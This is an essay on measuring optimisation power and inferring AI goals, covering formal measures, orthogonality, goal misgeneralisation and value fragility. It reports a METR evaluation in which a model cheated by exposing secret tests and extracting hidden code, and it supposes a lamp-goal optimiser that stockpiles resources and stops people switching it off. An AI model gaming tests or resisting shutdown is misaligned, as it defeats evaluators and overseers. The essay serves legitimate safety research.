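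The statement should also exclude utility functions that give every outcome the same value. Otherwise, by invariance under scaling, we could shrink any *u* towards zero without changing its score. At zero, all outcomes are equally good and the score must be 0, so continuity would force every score to be 0, which contradicts strict monotonicity. Excluding these functions loses little, since a system indifferent to everything has no goal to measure against.

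A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already proposed two measures of roughly this form. One divides the gain in expected utility by the standard deviation of utility at baseline. The other divides the gain by the largest gain possible, so that a perfect result scores 1. The steady system scores 0.39 on the first measure and 0.40 on the second, while the gambler scores −0.20 on both. For a given baseline and utility function, two measures of this form can differ only in their unit, so they always give the same ratio between two systems' gains. The commenter suggested replacing bits with a measure based on utilities, and the proposition supports that suggestion.

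MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's seventh requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird", has no formal definition, so there is no theorem that the seven requirements conflict. They wanted a measure that would stand to utility as information stands to probability and lead to insights that are hard to reach with expected utility alone. A measure that merely restates expected utility does not qualify. A clever choice of unit, depending in some subtle way on the baseline and the preferences, might still give a good measure based on utilities. They call their result moderately strong evidence against this, which seems fair, given that nobody in the discussion suggested such a unit.

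### Garrabrant's least disturbance

If we want something other than expected utility, we have to drop a requirement. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure that drops convex-linearity. It starts from the *disturbance* that an action causes, meaning how much it changes the distribution over outcomes, for better or worse. The optimisation power is then the smallest disturbance that would have produced an expected utility at least as high. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, a system that raises expected utility scores

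the minimum of KL(*p* ‖ *p′*) over all *p′* whose expected utility is at least that of *q*,

where KL(*p* ‖ *p′*) is the sum over outcomes of *p* log₂(*p*/*p′*). A system that lowers expected utility gets a negative score, equal in size to the least disturbance that would bring expected utility back to where it started.

Suppose there are only two outcomes, one good and one bad, each with a baseline probability of 1/2. A system raises the probability of the good one to 3/4. No smaller change would make the good outcome as likely, so the score is ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼), which is about 0.21 bits.

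The case with three outcomes shows why the formula takes a minimum. The steady system changes the world drastically, since it eliminates two of the three outcomes. But we could also reach an expected utility of 3 by lowering the probability of the worst outcome from 1/3 to 1/6 and adding the difference to the best. This is the smallest change that suffices, so the steady system scores only 0.14 bits. The gambler scores −0.02 bits. Multiplying the utilities by a positive constant or adding a constant to them doesn't change the scores, because the formula uses utilities only to rank distributions.

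The drawback is that individual outcomes no longer have scores we can average. In the case with two outcomes, suppose we toss a coin to decide whether to switch the system on. The good outcome then has probability 5/8, and the score is about 0.05 bits, less than half of 0.21. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to having Shannon's entropy, the average information in a message, without a measure of the information in any particular message. They think how much this matters depends on how attached one is to the analogy with information theory.

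The measure has a more serious problem when the good outcome becomes certain. The score is 2.3 bits at a probability of 0.99 and 4.0 bits at 0.999, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. A system that always gets the best outcome therefore scores infinity, whether that outcome had an even chance at baseline or 1 chance in 2,048, so the measure cannot distinguish a perfectly reliable coin-turner from a perfectly reliable tidying robot. The score is also strangely asymmetric, because making the bad outcome certain in our coin example scores only −1 bit.

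The infinity comes from the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. If we put the baseline second, as we did in the kitchen example in the first section, raising the probability to 3/4 scores 0.19 bits, raising it to 1 scores 1 bit, and the tidying robot scores 11 bits. The last two scores match those on Yudkowsky's measure. Garrabrant's idea allows other measures of disturbance, so reversing the order looks like a repair rather than a different proposal.

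### Does optimisation need utilities?

Altair holds that only agents need utilities, and so would reject the search for a measure based on them. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page on Dovetail's wiki, develops this view. It uses one ordering for a system's states and another for moments in time, and a system optimises if its state moves up the first ordering as time passes. The definition requires no numbers. Its advantage is that a theorem that assumes only two orderings applies to a rolling ball as well as to a planning machine, and can't fail because somebody chose the wrong utilities.

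One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* wondered whether even a ball could have something like a utility function. If the ball gets stuck in a large hole ten times as often as in a small one, we could give the large hole more weight. But the commenter recognised that it would be circular to derive the weights from where the ball usually ends up and then use them to measure how well it gets there.

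*Order-theoretic optimization* concedes that we can use an ordering to tell whether a system is moving upwards, but not easily to tell whether one system is optimising more strongly than another. It says that comparing strength would typically require a probability measure, or even a utility function. This seems to settle much of the dispute, because an ordering is enough to establish that something is optimising, while comparing strength requires a baseline and, where results are uncertain, utilities.

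Dovetail uses utilities in its later work when it has to deal with risk. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser as a rule that takes a baseline, a numerical target and an "optimizing power" *k*, and returns a new distribution over states of the world. At *k* = 0 the distribution is the baseline. As *k* increases, the expected value of the target never falls, and in the limit it approaches the highest value available.

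One of their examples, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies the baseline probability of each state by e to the power *k* times its value, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With our three outcomes, *k* = 1 gives the best outcome a probability of 0.72 and raises the expected utility to about 3.7. But if we multiply the utilities by ten, *k* = 0.1 gives the same behaviour, so *k* has no meaning until we choose a unit of utility. We also can't compare *k* between different kinds of optimiser, since another of their examples jumps straight to the best state for any *k* above zero. These ambiguities don't matter for Cross and colleagues' purpose, because they need *k* only to describe what happens as power grows.

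### How much of the goal each measure requires

How much we must find out about a system's goal depends on which measure we use. To apply Yudkowsky's formula to a single known outcome, we need only the set of outcomes that the system ranks at least as high. We don't need to know how it ranks the outcomes within that set, or the worse ones. To average over uncertain results, we need such a set for each possible outcome, but we still don't need utilities.

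Garrabrant's measure and the normalised forms of expected utility require more than a ranking of outcomes. With *n* outcomes, we can set the utility of the worst to 0 and the best to 1, which leaves *n* − 2 numbers to find. In the kitchen example, these are the utilities of the chipped mug and of the mug still on the table. To find them, we would have to observe the system choosing between gambles or get equivalent information in some other way. *Preference*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, traces the use of gambles to Frank Ramsey in 1926.

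Altair's formula requires a zero point as well, and Wentworth's saving in bits requires a unit. Elicitation cannot find either for an agent that maximises expected utility, because the agent's choices don't depend on them. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that real systems may choose more like the Boltzmann optimiser, favouring better options without always taking the best, and that the scale of their utilities would then matter. But the scale would affect their behaviour only when multiplied by *k*, so we could not tell a strong optimiser with mild preferences from a weak optimiser with intense ones.

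A wrong guess about a utility can reverse a comparison. Suppose we know how a system ranks our three outcomes, and that the worst has utility 0 and the best 4, but we guess that the middle one has utility 1 when it is really 3. We would conclude that the steady system does worse than the baseline and the gambler does better, when the opposite is true. The comparison reverses when the middle utility passes 2. Yudkowsky's measure gives the steady system 0.58 bits and the gambler 0.79 for any middle utility between 0 and 4, so the wrong guess doesn't affect it, but it favours the gambler even when the gambler does worse than the baseline.

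## Whose goal to measure against, and why an unsafe optimiser's goal differs from human values

A machine can bring about any of sixteen outcomes, all equally likely without it, and it brings about the one it ranks first. The chance of an outcome at least that good was 1 in 16, so the machine has shown 4 bits of optimisation power on its own ranking. We can assume for now that people agree with one another, and that they rank the same outcome twelfth. Twelve of the sixteen outcomes are at least as good for them, so on their ranking the machine has shown about 0.42 bits (−log₂(12/16)).

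Both calculations use the same machine and the same baseline. With no machine, the average score is about 1.23 bits on any ranking of sixteen equally likely outcomes. The machine therefore scores 2.77 bits above that average on its own ranking and 0.82 bits below it on ours.

Yudkowsky's formula never gives a negative number, because no probability is greater than 1. If the machine always brought about the outcome that people rank last, it would score 0, and anyone who saw only that score would think it harmless. A destructive optimiser therefore looks weak when measured against human values. Reversing the human ranking only partly solves this problem. Five of the sixteen outcomes are at least as bad as the machine's result, which people rank twelfth, so the result scores 1.68 bits on the reversed ranking. That is still well below 4 bits, because the machine's goal was not to cause harm.

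If the two rankings are unrelated, the machine's top-ranked outcome is a random draw on the human ranking, where it averages 1.23 bits, the same as with no machine. As the machine gains options, its score on its own ranking rises to 10 bits with 1,024 outcomes and 20 bits with about a million, while its average on the human ranking never exceeds 1.44 bits. Someone who measured only against human values would not see that the machine was becoming more powerful.

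Measures based on expected utility can at least go below zero. If human utilities fall by one from each rank to the next, the twelfth outcome is 3.5 units worse than the baseline average, so its negative score shows the harm. But a clumsy machine that was trying to help could get the same score. People guarding against a machine need to know whether it is clumsy or skilfully pursuing a different goal, because a clumsy machine will probably be no better at getting around them than it was at helping them.

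### Yardsticks that the examiner chooses

Nobody should call a machine that fills the world with paperclips stupid because it makes no staples. The same mistake can creep into a formal measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact, they let the agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, with total reward never exceeding 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

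Υ(π) = the sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's description complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Nobody can compute K exactly, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, but the formula still orders some agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one environment among many. An agent that merely keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher.

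Legg and Hutter specify the agent's goal through reward. They wanted to set an agent different tasks without assuming that it understands language, so they borrowed the method of animal trainers, who reward the behaviour they want. They accept that this, in a sense, fixes the agent's goal as getting reward. An agent that wants something else gets credit only when the environment happens to reward its actions.

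Adding up over every possible environment doesn't remove the problem. One environment might give a reward of 1 if there are paperclips at the end and 0 if there are none, while another does the reverse. An agent that ignores reward behaves the same way in both, so its two rewards always add up to 1. If the two environments had equal weight, every such agent would average one half across them, however skilled it was at making paperclips.

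Legg and Hutter call the agent that acts at random the least intelligent, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". They need this exception because an agent that found the reward in every environment and avoided it would score lowest, even though doing so would take considerable intelligence. They also argue that intelligence without any objective would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. That is a good reason to require a goal, but the goal doesn't have to be the examiner's. A machine pursuing its own goal can have enormous practical consequences while scoring badly on ours. Their remarks on animals support this: because people devise the tests, the tests may favour human senses and motives, and if success meant having the most offspring, bacteria might count as the most intelligent life on earth.

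METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, encountered the same dependence when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It was estimating the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

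METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated gives 71 hours, with a very wide interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because little data then remains on the long tasks. The model's behaviour is the same in all three calculations, but the estimate changes more than twentyfold depending on whether the task is taken to be solving the problem within the rules or getting a solution accepted.

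METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The figures also don't identify the model's goal. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may reflect how the model interpreted its task. The evaluation shows that the score depends on the standard used, and this would be true even if the model had no goals of its own.

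### Can a very capable system want anything?

The usual argument that an AI system's own goal may differ from human values has three premises: the system's competence doesn't determine its goal, training selects behaviour that many different goals would produce, and human values are a small part of the range of possible goals.

The first premise is the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for good plans can serve any purpose, so skill at it doesn't determine the purpose. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares normally about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he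 could still be superb at planning. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, since a brilliant planner might be unable to grasp them.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky supports the claim by imagining an alien who credibly offers people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning.

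Neither argument shows that such minds are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises advocates for moving from the claim that unfriendly AI is possible to the much stronger claim that it is probable, and the founding papers for encouraging this. Bostrom does say in a footnote that he is talking about logical possibility, and he doesn't claim that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. The criticism still matters, because the thesis establishes only that competence doesn't guarantee good goals. Any claim about likelihood has to come from the other two premises.

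Yudkowsky also gives a strong form of the thesis, on which creating an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than computing how to pursue that goal. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the institute Yudkowsky founded, rejects this in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She doubts that a mind divides neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same.

One of Taylor's arguments is that having a utility function, meaning consistent preferences over every gamble, takes more computation than a simple agent can manage in a complicated world. Highly intelligent agents will tend to make their preferences more consistent, because inconsistent preferences expose an agent to series of trades that leave it worse off. Intelligence should therefore tend to correlate with consistent preferences. Taylor also points out that an animal that can't do mathematics won't value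 mathematical beauty.

Another argument is that a more intelligent agent has a better theory of what the world contains, and the concepts in its goal, such as paperclips, may not fit naturally into that theory. Taylor compares this to lining up an old floor plan with a house that turns out to have more rooms, connected differently. The old plan can be stretched to fit, but she knows of no satisfactory rule for doing so. People's values also shift when they think about ethics, and she finds it hard to explain all of these shifts as new information applied to fixed values.

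Taylor concludes that values change as intelligence grows but don't all converge. She guesses that intelligence and values are only 3 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean full independence, but admits that it is unclear what the number means. A commenter guessed 60 degrees.

Taylor's arguments weaken the strong thesis more than the first premise, which needs only the possibility of a very capable system with inhuman goals. She accepts that possibility, since she denies that superintelligent systems would necessarily be good and thinks it impossible to align one with human values as they now are. But her view creates a problem for measurement. If a system's goal changes as it becomes more intelligent, measuring each year's version against its own goal means using a different goal each time, and some of the rise in its score may come from the change in how it ranks outcomes.

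### What training selects

Two goals that produce the same behaviour in every training situation get the same score. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. CoinRun is the best-known case, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it as its example.

In another experiment alongside CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so it had to choose between the colour and the shape of its old target. It went for the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving aside cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The reward had been correct in every training maze, but it did not favour colour over shape.

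In another experiment, the researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so keys were always worth having. When they instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The surplus keys earned it nothing, and fetching them delayed its reward.

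Langosco and colleagues count a failure in a new environment as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent earns little reward and its behaviour fits the pursuit of some goal better than it fits a rule that optimises nothing. Applying this distinction needs care. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from any interest in coins.

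More varied training can help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also collected coins placed elsewhere in the level. The maze experiments needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right-hand corner, and then widened the region where the cheese could appear, the agents kept relying on its location until the region was quite large.

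*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains mathematically why rare exceptions in training may not prevent an agent from learning the wrong policy. In its example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left-hand corner of a maze. Suppose total reward ranges from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then falls short of the best possible average reward by at most 0.01, so if training can end with any policy within 0.01 of the best, it can end with this one. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of mazes after training, and going to the corner in those mazes reduces the reward by more than 0.8, the average loss is more than 0.72.

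Their remedy is to train on the mazes where the agent has the most *regret*, meaning it falls furthest short of the best policy. While the mouse ignores the cheese, an adversary that selects for high regret will keep moving the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within a small margin of the lowest possible worst-case regret loses at most that margin on any mixture of the available mazes. In their experiments, standard training produced the wrong goal. Regret-based methods were more robust but sometimes failed too.

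The proof assumes that designers can train the agent in situations where the two goals diverge, and that the reward is correct in those situations. Both assumptions seem least likely to hold in the cases that matter most. Nobody can repeatedly stage a convincing situation in which an AI system could overpower its makers. The proof that ordinary training can go wrong shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but not how often a particular training method will produce it.

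Language models offer some evidence from outside video games. The model that Arghal and colleagues studied succeeded every time when a key opened a door on the way to the goal, but it sometimes picked up a useless key when there was no door. They conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions did not always override the association. If they are right, this tendency came from the model's training data.

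### How close to human values is close enough?

Bostrom pictures a space of all possible minds in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but in this space they are close together. An artificial mind could be far from both, and its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom thinks such simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than human ones.

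Human values occupy a small part of the space of possible goals, and how small depends on how we weight each goal. If we halve a goal's weight for each extra bit of its description complexity, calculating pi gets far more weight than everything people care about. But developers don't pick goals at random. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and then its developers train it to be helpful in ordinary human situations. Optimists infer that its goals will probably end up close to ours. They add that human values can't be very complicated, since children pick them up in a few years, and that language models already judge moral questions well.

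This is a serious objection to any argument that only counts possible goals. Bostrom allows that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit its motives, but warns that the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. Human writing is a much less direct source of motives than a human brain. Children also start with brains that evolution has prepared for human life. A system that can predict what people value need not value it too. If Arghal and colleagues' conjecture is right, the model with the useless key had picked up something from human culture, but it was a habit of collecting keys rather than a human value.

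A goal close to human values may also lead to bad outcomes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines Yudkowsky's view that value is *fragile*, so that a small error in defining a good future can remove almost everything worthwhile from it. For instance, a powerful optimiser whose goal left out our dislike of boredom might fill the future with a single superb experience, repeated for ever. The general argument is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a stand-in for what we want stops being a good guide once we optimise hard for it. Two goals can match on ordinary outcomes but differ on the extreme ones that only a powerful optimiser can reach. The outcome the optimiser ranks highest might then be no better for us than one picked at random, just as if its ranking were unrelated to ours.

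Carlsmith notes Katja Grace's reply that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special ways of being slightly different. He himself worries that the argument applies equally to people. Some of his friends would accept endlessly repeated bliss, or a life of perfect experiences inside a machine. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, agree about a great deal with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Yet given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. If every small difference is fatal, most people's values are disastrous by one another's standards. Anyone who replies that shared biology and upbringing keep the differences from being fatal has to show that they do, and that nothing similar could work for an AI system.

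Carlsmith thinks that many people would produce a future far better than one full of paperclips. He also distrusts the test, which asks how much we would like the universe after someone rearranged all of it to suit a single utility function. His argument counts against requiring an AI system's goal to match human values exactly. It gives much less support to a goal that matches them only in the situations that training covered.

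### Is the claim true by definition?

On one reading, an unsafe optimiser's goal differs from human values by definition. If a system's goal is whatever its behaviour maximises, and "unsafe" means that its behaviour reliably leads to outcomes people rank low, then its goal can't match human values. Experiments could test the claim only if we could identify a system's goal separately from the results it gets.

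Suppose a system that runs a power grid has exactly the same goal as the people who depend on it, but has one false belief about how certain transformers behave in extreme heat. In 99 weeks out of 100 it achieves the best of sixteen equally likely outcomes, and in the remaining week it causes the worst, a long blackout during a heatwave. Its ranking of outcomes is the same as the human one, so it averages 3.96 bits on both. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst −1,000, its expected utility is about −9. The system is a powerful optimiser on the ordinal measure, and it is unsafe even though its goal is the same as ours. Bostrom allows for such cases when he says that even a superintelligent agent could lack full instrumental rationality in some domain.

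Disaster can also happen without bad judgement. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for answering yes, and soon learns to always say yes. When the player says yes for the thirteenth time, the questioner shoots them. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and survived.

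We can correct the grid system by telling it the truth about the transformers, because it ranks a blackout as low as we do. Better information would only make a system with a hostile goal more effective. The claim that an unsafe optimiser's goal differs from human values does hold for a system that correctly foresees an outcome people rank near the bottom, could achieve a better one, and brings about the bad one anyway, since it plainly doesn't share their ranking. This version of the claim is close to a tautology, and the real dispute is over how likely training is to produce such a system.

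A goal can also differ from human values without being dangerous. Suppose a system's only goal is that a certain lamp be blue at noon. The lamp is blue in eight of the sixteen outcomes, and the goal ranks those eight equally. The system scores 1 bit whenever it succeeds. If its method has no side effects, the outcome is still random with respect to human values, so people are on average no worse off than before.

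Whether the lamp system stays harmless depends on how hard it pursues its goal. If it cares only about maximising expected utility, it will prefer a 99.99 per cent chance of a blue lamp to a 99.9 per cent chance, however much harm this does to everybody else. It might stockpile spare parts or stop people from switching it off, since resources and survival help with almost any goal. All the harm could come from pursuing this improvement, which raises the system's average score on its own ranking by less than a thousandth of a bit.

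## Measures that do not assume the goal is known

Someone flips a coin thirty times and records a random-looking string of heads and tails. The chance of getting exactly this string was 1 in 2³⁰, about one in a billion. If a mind controlled the coin and wanted this string, it has shown 30 bits of optimisation power. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky asks how we know that no mind wanted it. We can ask the same about any string, so anyone allowed to choose the goal after seeing the result can credit a fair coin with 30 bits.

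Naming the goal in advance would prevent this, but we can't do that for a system whose goal we don't know. We have to infer the goal from the same behaviour we want to score.

### Every system maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function. If a function gives 1 to the exact history of everything a system ever does and 0 to every other history, the system maximises it perfectly. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. We can describe doing so as the thermostat's goal, and we can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill.

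We can also keep the utility function fixed and choose beliefs that make the system's behaviour optimal, since any behaviour is optimal for an agent who is certain that anything else leads to disaster. Abel and colleagues point out that a reward of zero for everything is also consistent with every system. Shah would count human well-being as a goal, but not "follow this particular policy" or "pick actions that start with the letter A". He admits that he doesn't know how to make this distinction in theory.

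Yudkowsky's remedy is to count the bits needed to state the goal. Sending the record of the thirty flips to somebody who assumes that the coin is fair takes 30 bits, one for each flip. We could instead tell them that a mind controls the coin and wants this string, but naming the string also takes 30 bits, and saying that there is a mind takes a few more. This message is longer, so assuming the goal does nothing to explain the flips.

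By contrast, attributing a goal to a chess player who always wins can shorten the message. Suppose it takes 50 bits to say that a very strong mind wants to win at chess. If we would otherwise give each game even odds, each win then takes about one bit less to describe, so after 200 wins the message is about 150 bits shorter overall. In general, we use some of the evidence to establish that an optimiser exists, some to infer what it wants and some to infer how strong it is. These inferences must then predict the remaining evidence well enough to leave a net saving in bits, which Yudkowsky calls an epistemic profit.

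Yudkowsky adds that there must be no better description that leaves optimisation out. Whether this condition holds depends on the observer, since a mind that could follow our brains as we follow the moving parts of a machine might not need the idea that humans want things. The remedy can return one goal, or several if they shorten the message equally well, but he gives no procedure for finding them.

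### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, has turned the idea of charging for a goal into a definition. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least *g* if there are a prior ζ and a utility function *U* such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(*U*) + *g*.

The *prior* ζ is a set of starting beliefs about how the world responds to the agent's actions. A policy does at least as well as π if its expected utility, calculated with *U* and these beliefs, is at least as high. C is a measure of complexity, so C(*U*) penalises goals that are complicated to state. D is the KL divergence between ζ and a default prior, ζ₀, which gives simple worlds more weight than complicated ones. This term penalises beliefs that differ from the default, and the penalty is very large for beliefs that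 come close to ruling out a possible world.

To calculate the score, we find the simplest policy that does as well as the observed one, then subtract the complexities of the goal and the beliefs from the complexity of that policy. We use the goal and beliefs that give the highest score.

If a machine prints the results of our thirty coin flips, and its goal is to print exactly that string, any policy that does as well must contain the string, which takes about 30 bits. The utility function must contain the same 30 bits, so the gain cancels and the score is about zero. A machine that prints thirty heads also scores about zero, because both the policy and the goal are very simple.

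A high score requires a goal that is much simpler than any way of achieving it. Kosoy's C therefore adds to the length of a program the logarithm of its running time, a term for memory, and similar terms for the time and memory spent preparing the program, for example by training it. Each of these terms has its own weight. Because of the logarithm, trying out 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities adds about as much to C as writing a 100-bit answer into the program.

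This answers a complaint about Yudkowsky's measure, which can give 100 bits both to a calculator that subtracts and to a machine that solves logical formulas. Suppose a machine can solve any formula with 100 variables, and that no method is much quicker than trying every combination, which nobody has proved. Checking a solution is easy, so the goal is simple, but every policy that achieves it is about 100 bits more complex. If we ignore the complexity of the beliefs, the machine scores about 100. The calculator scores about zero because its goal and subtraction are both simple.

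If we fix the goal and the beliefs, Kosoy's measure is essentially Yudkowsky's, with policies in place of outcomes. The baseline gives each policy a weight proportional to 2 to the power −C, where C is the policy's complexity. The total weight of the policies that do at least as well as the agent's comes mostly from the simplest of them, so the negative logarithm of that total is roughly the simplest policy's complexity. Kosoy also subtracts penalties for the goal and the beliefs, but these are constants when both are fixed.

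In the version that counts only program length, the choice of programming language changes the score by at most a constant, whereas it can change Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence radically. The constant could still be much larger than the score in an example as small as thirty coin flips.

### The wrapper objection and the search for a unique goal

A critic objected that any policy can be turned into a reward function and back. The reward function rewards the system only for doing what the policy does, and a short wrapper program can read the right actions off it and perform them. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than this reward function, and any policy seems to count as optimal with almost no added complexity.

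Kosoy replied that such a contrived reward function gives a score of about zero, as it should, because a high score requires the policy to have a much longer description than the goal. The critic answered that no policy could meet this requirement, because anything that shortens the reward function also shortens the policy through the wrapper. Kosoy responded that this holds only for contrived reward functions. A wrapper can copy moves from a reward function that lists them, but the goal "win at chess" lists none.

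Her reply works if the measure penalises computation as well as program length. If only program length counts, a more powerful wrapper can try every policy and keep the one that does best by the given goal and beliefs. This wrapper has a fixed length, so the best policy can never be much more complex than the goal and the beliefs together. Kosoy at first thought this ruled out a measure based on program length alone. She later noticed an exception, because the standard default prior is a mixture of every computable world and no program can calculate it exactly. High scores are then possible, but only a policy that no computer could run would get an infinite one. The version that penalises computation seems more useful for machines that anyone can build.

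Kosoy's score is a matter of degree, but each score is justified by at least one pair consisting of a goal and a set of beliefs. If many very different pairs justify the same score, we still don't know what the agent's goal is. Kosoy conjectured that highly intelligent agents have nearly unique goals. More exactly, she conjectured that for any such pair and any small margin ε, there is a level *g* with the following property. If a policy scores at least *g* with this pair and also with a second pair, then the best policy for the second pair is at most ε worse than the best policy for the first, judged by the first pair. The two goals may be stated differently, but pursuing the second perfectly would satisfy the first almost completely.

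If true, the conjecture would soften Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences. A commenter objected that two different utility functions can have the same best policy, so the conjecture would not let us infer which one the agent has. Kosoy answered that she wanted to act on the goal rather than identify it. An observer with more computing power could use the inferred goal to do what the agent was trying to do, but better. She added that she now thought her formal statement was false, though a different version might work.

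Her answer makes sense for someone who wants to help the agent. It works less well for measuring optimisation power, because two goals can share a best policy and still rank the other outcomes differently. An agent that falls short of the best outcome can then get a different score under each goal. Kosoy's definition gives a degree and a set of possible goals, and nobody knows how large the set is.

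### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and three colleagues propose that a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions by supposing that it optimises that function. They call this measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.

To make predictions from a utility function, they need to know how an agent with that goal would behave. They don't want to assume that it is perfect. For every level of success that an agent could reach, they therefore take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible otherwise. When there is a single decision, these policies choose each action with a probability proportional to e to the power β times its expected utility, as the Boltzmann optimiser does with outcomes. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β increases the agent chooses the best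 action more reliably. The score of a policy π is

MEG(π) = the maximum over β of E[log π_β(*d*) − log(1/*n*)],

where π_β(*d*) is the probability that the model gave to the decision actually taken, *n* is the number of options, and the average is over the decisions that π makes. If there are several decisions, we add up their terms.

In the paper's example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The model that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. On average, this model does 0.28 bits better than a coin toss at predicting the mouse (0.19 with the natural logarithms the paper uses). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit.

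If we don't know the goal, we calculate the score for every utility function in some class and take the highest. The class can contain, for example, every utility function that depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese. There are then three possibilities: the mouse likes cheese, dislikes it or doesn't care. We can report the utility function with the highest score as the inferred goal, or several if they tie.

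The algorithm for a known goal starts with a guess for β and works backwards from the last decision to find the model's policy. It then raises β if the observed system has higher expected utility than the model, and lowers β if the system has lower expected utility, so that β approaches its best value. For an unknown goal, a neural network supplies the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network and β together to improve the predictions. This search can get stuck on a utility function that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so in general it gives a lower bound on the true score.

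MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30 per cent chance of pushing it one square further up. The goal square is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

In one experiment, agents made a random move with probability ε and otherwise followed the best policy. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the score for the environment's actual reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, in natural-logarithm units, and the score with an unknown goal fell from 26.1 to 2.9. By ε = 0.9, both scores were below 0.1, as expected, since an agent that moves at random doesn't appear to have any goal.

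The gap at ε = 0.1 is more surprising, because a utility function found by the neural network predicted the agent's behaviour far better than the reward the agent was built to pursue. One likely reason is that the model treats disastrous mistakes as much less likely than minor ones, whereas these agents made random moves regardless of the consequences. If so, the algorithm found a different goal because its model of mistakes was wrong.

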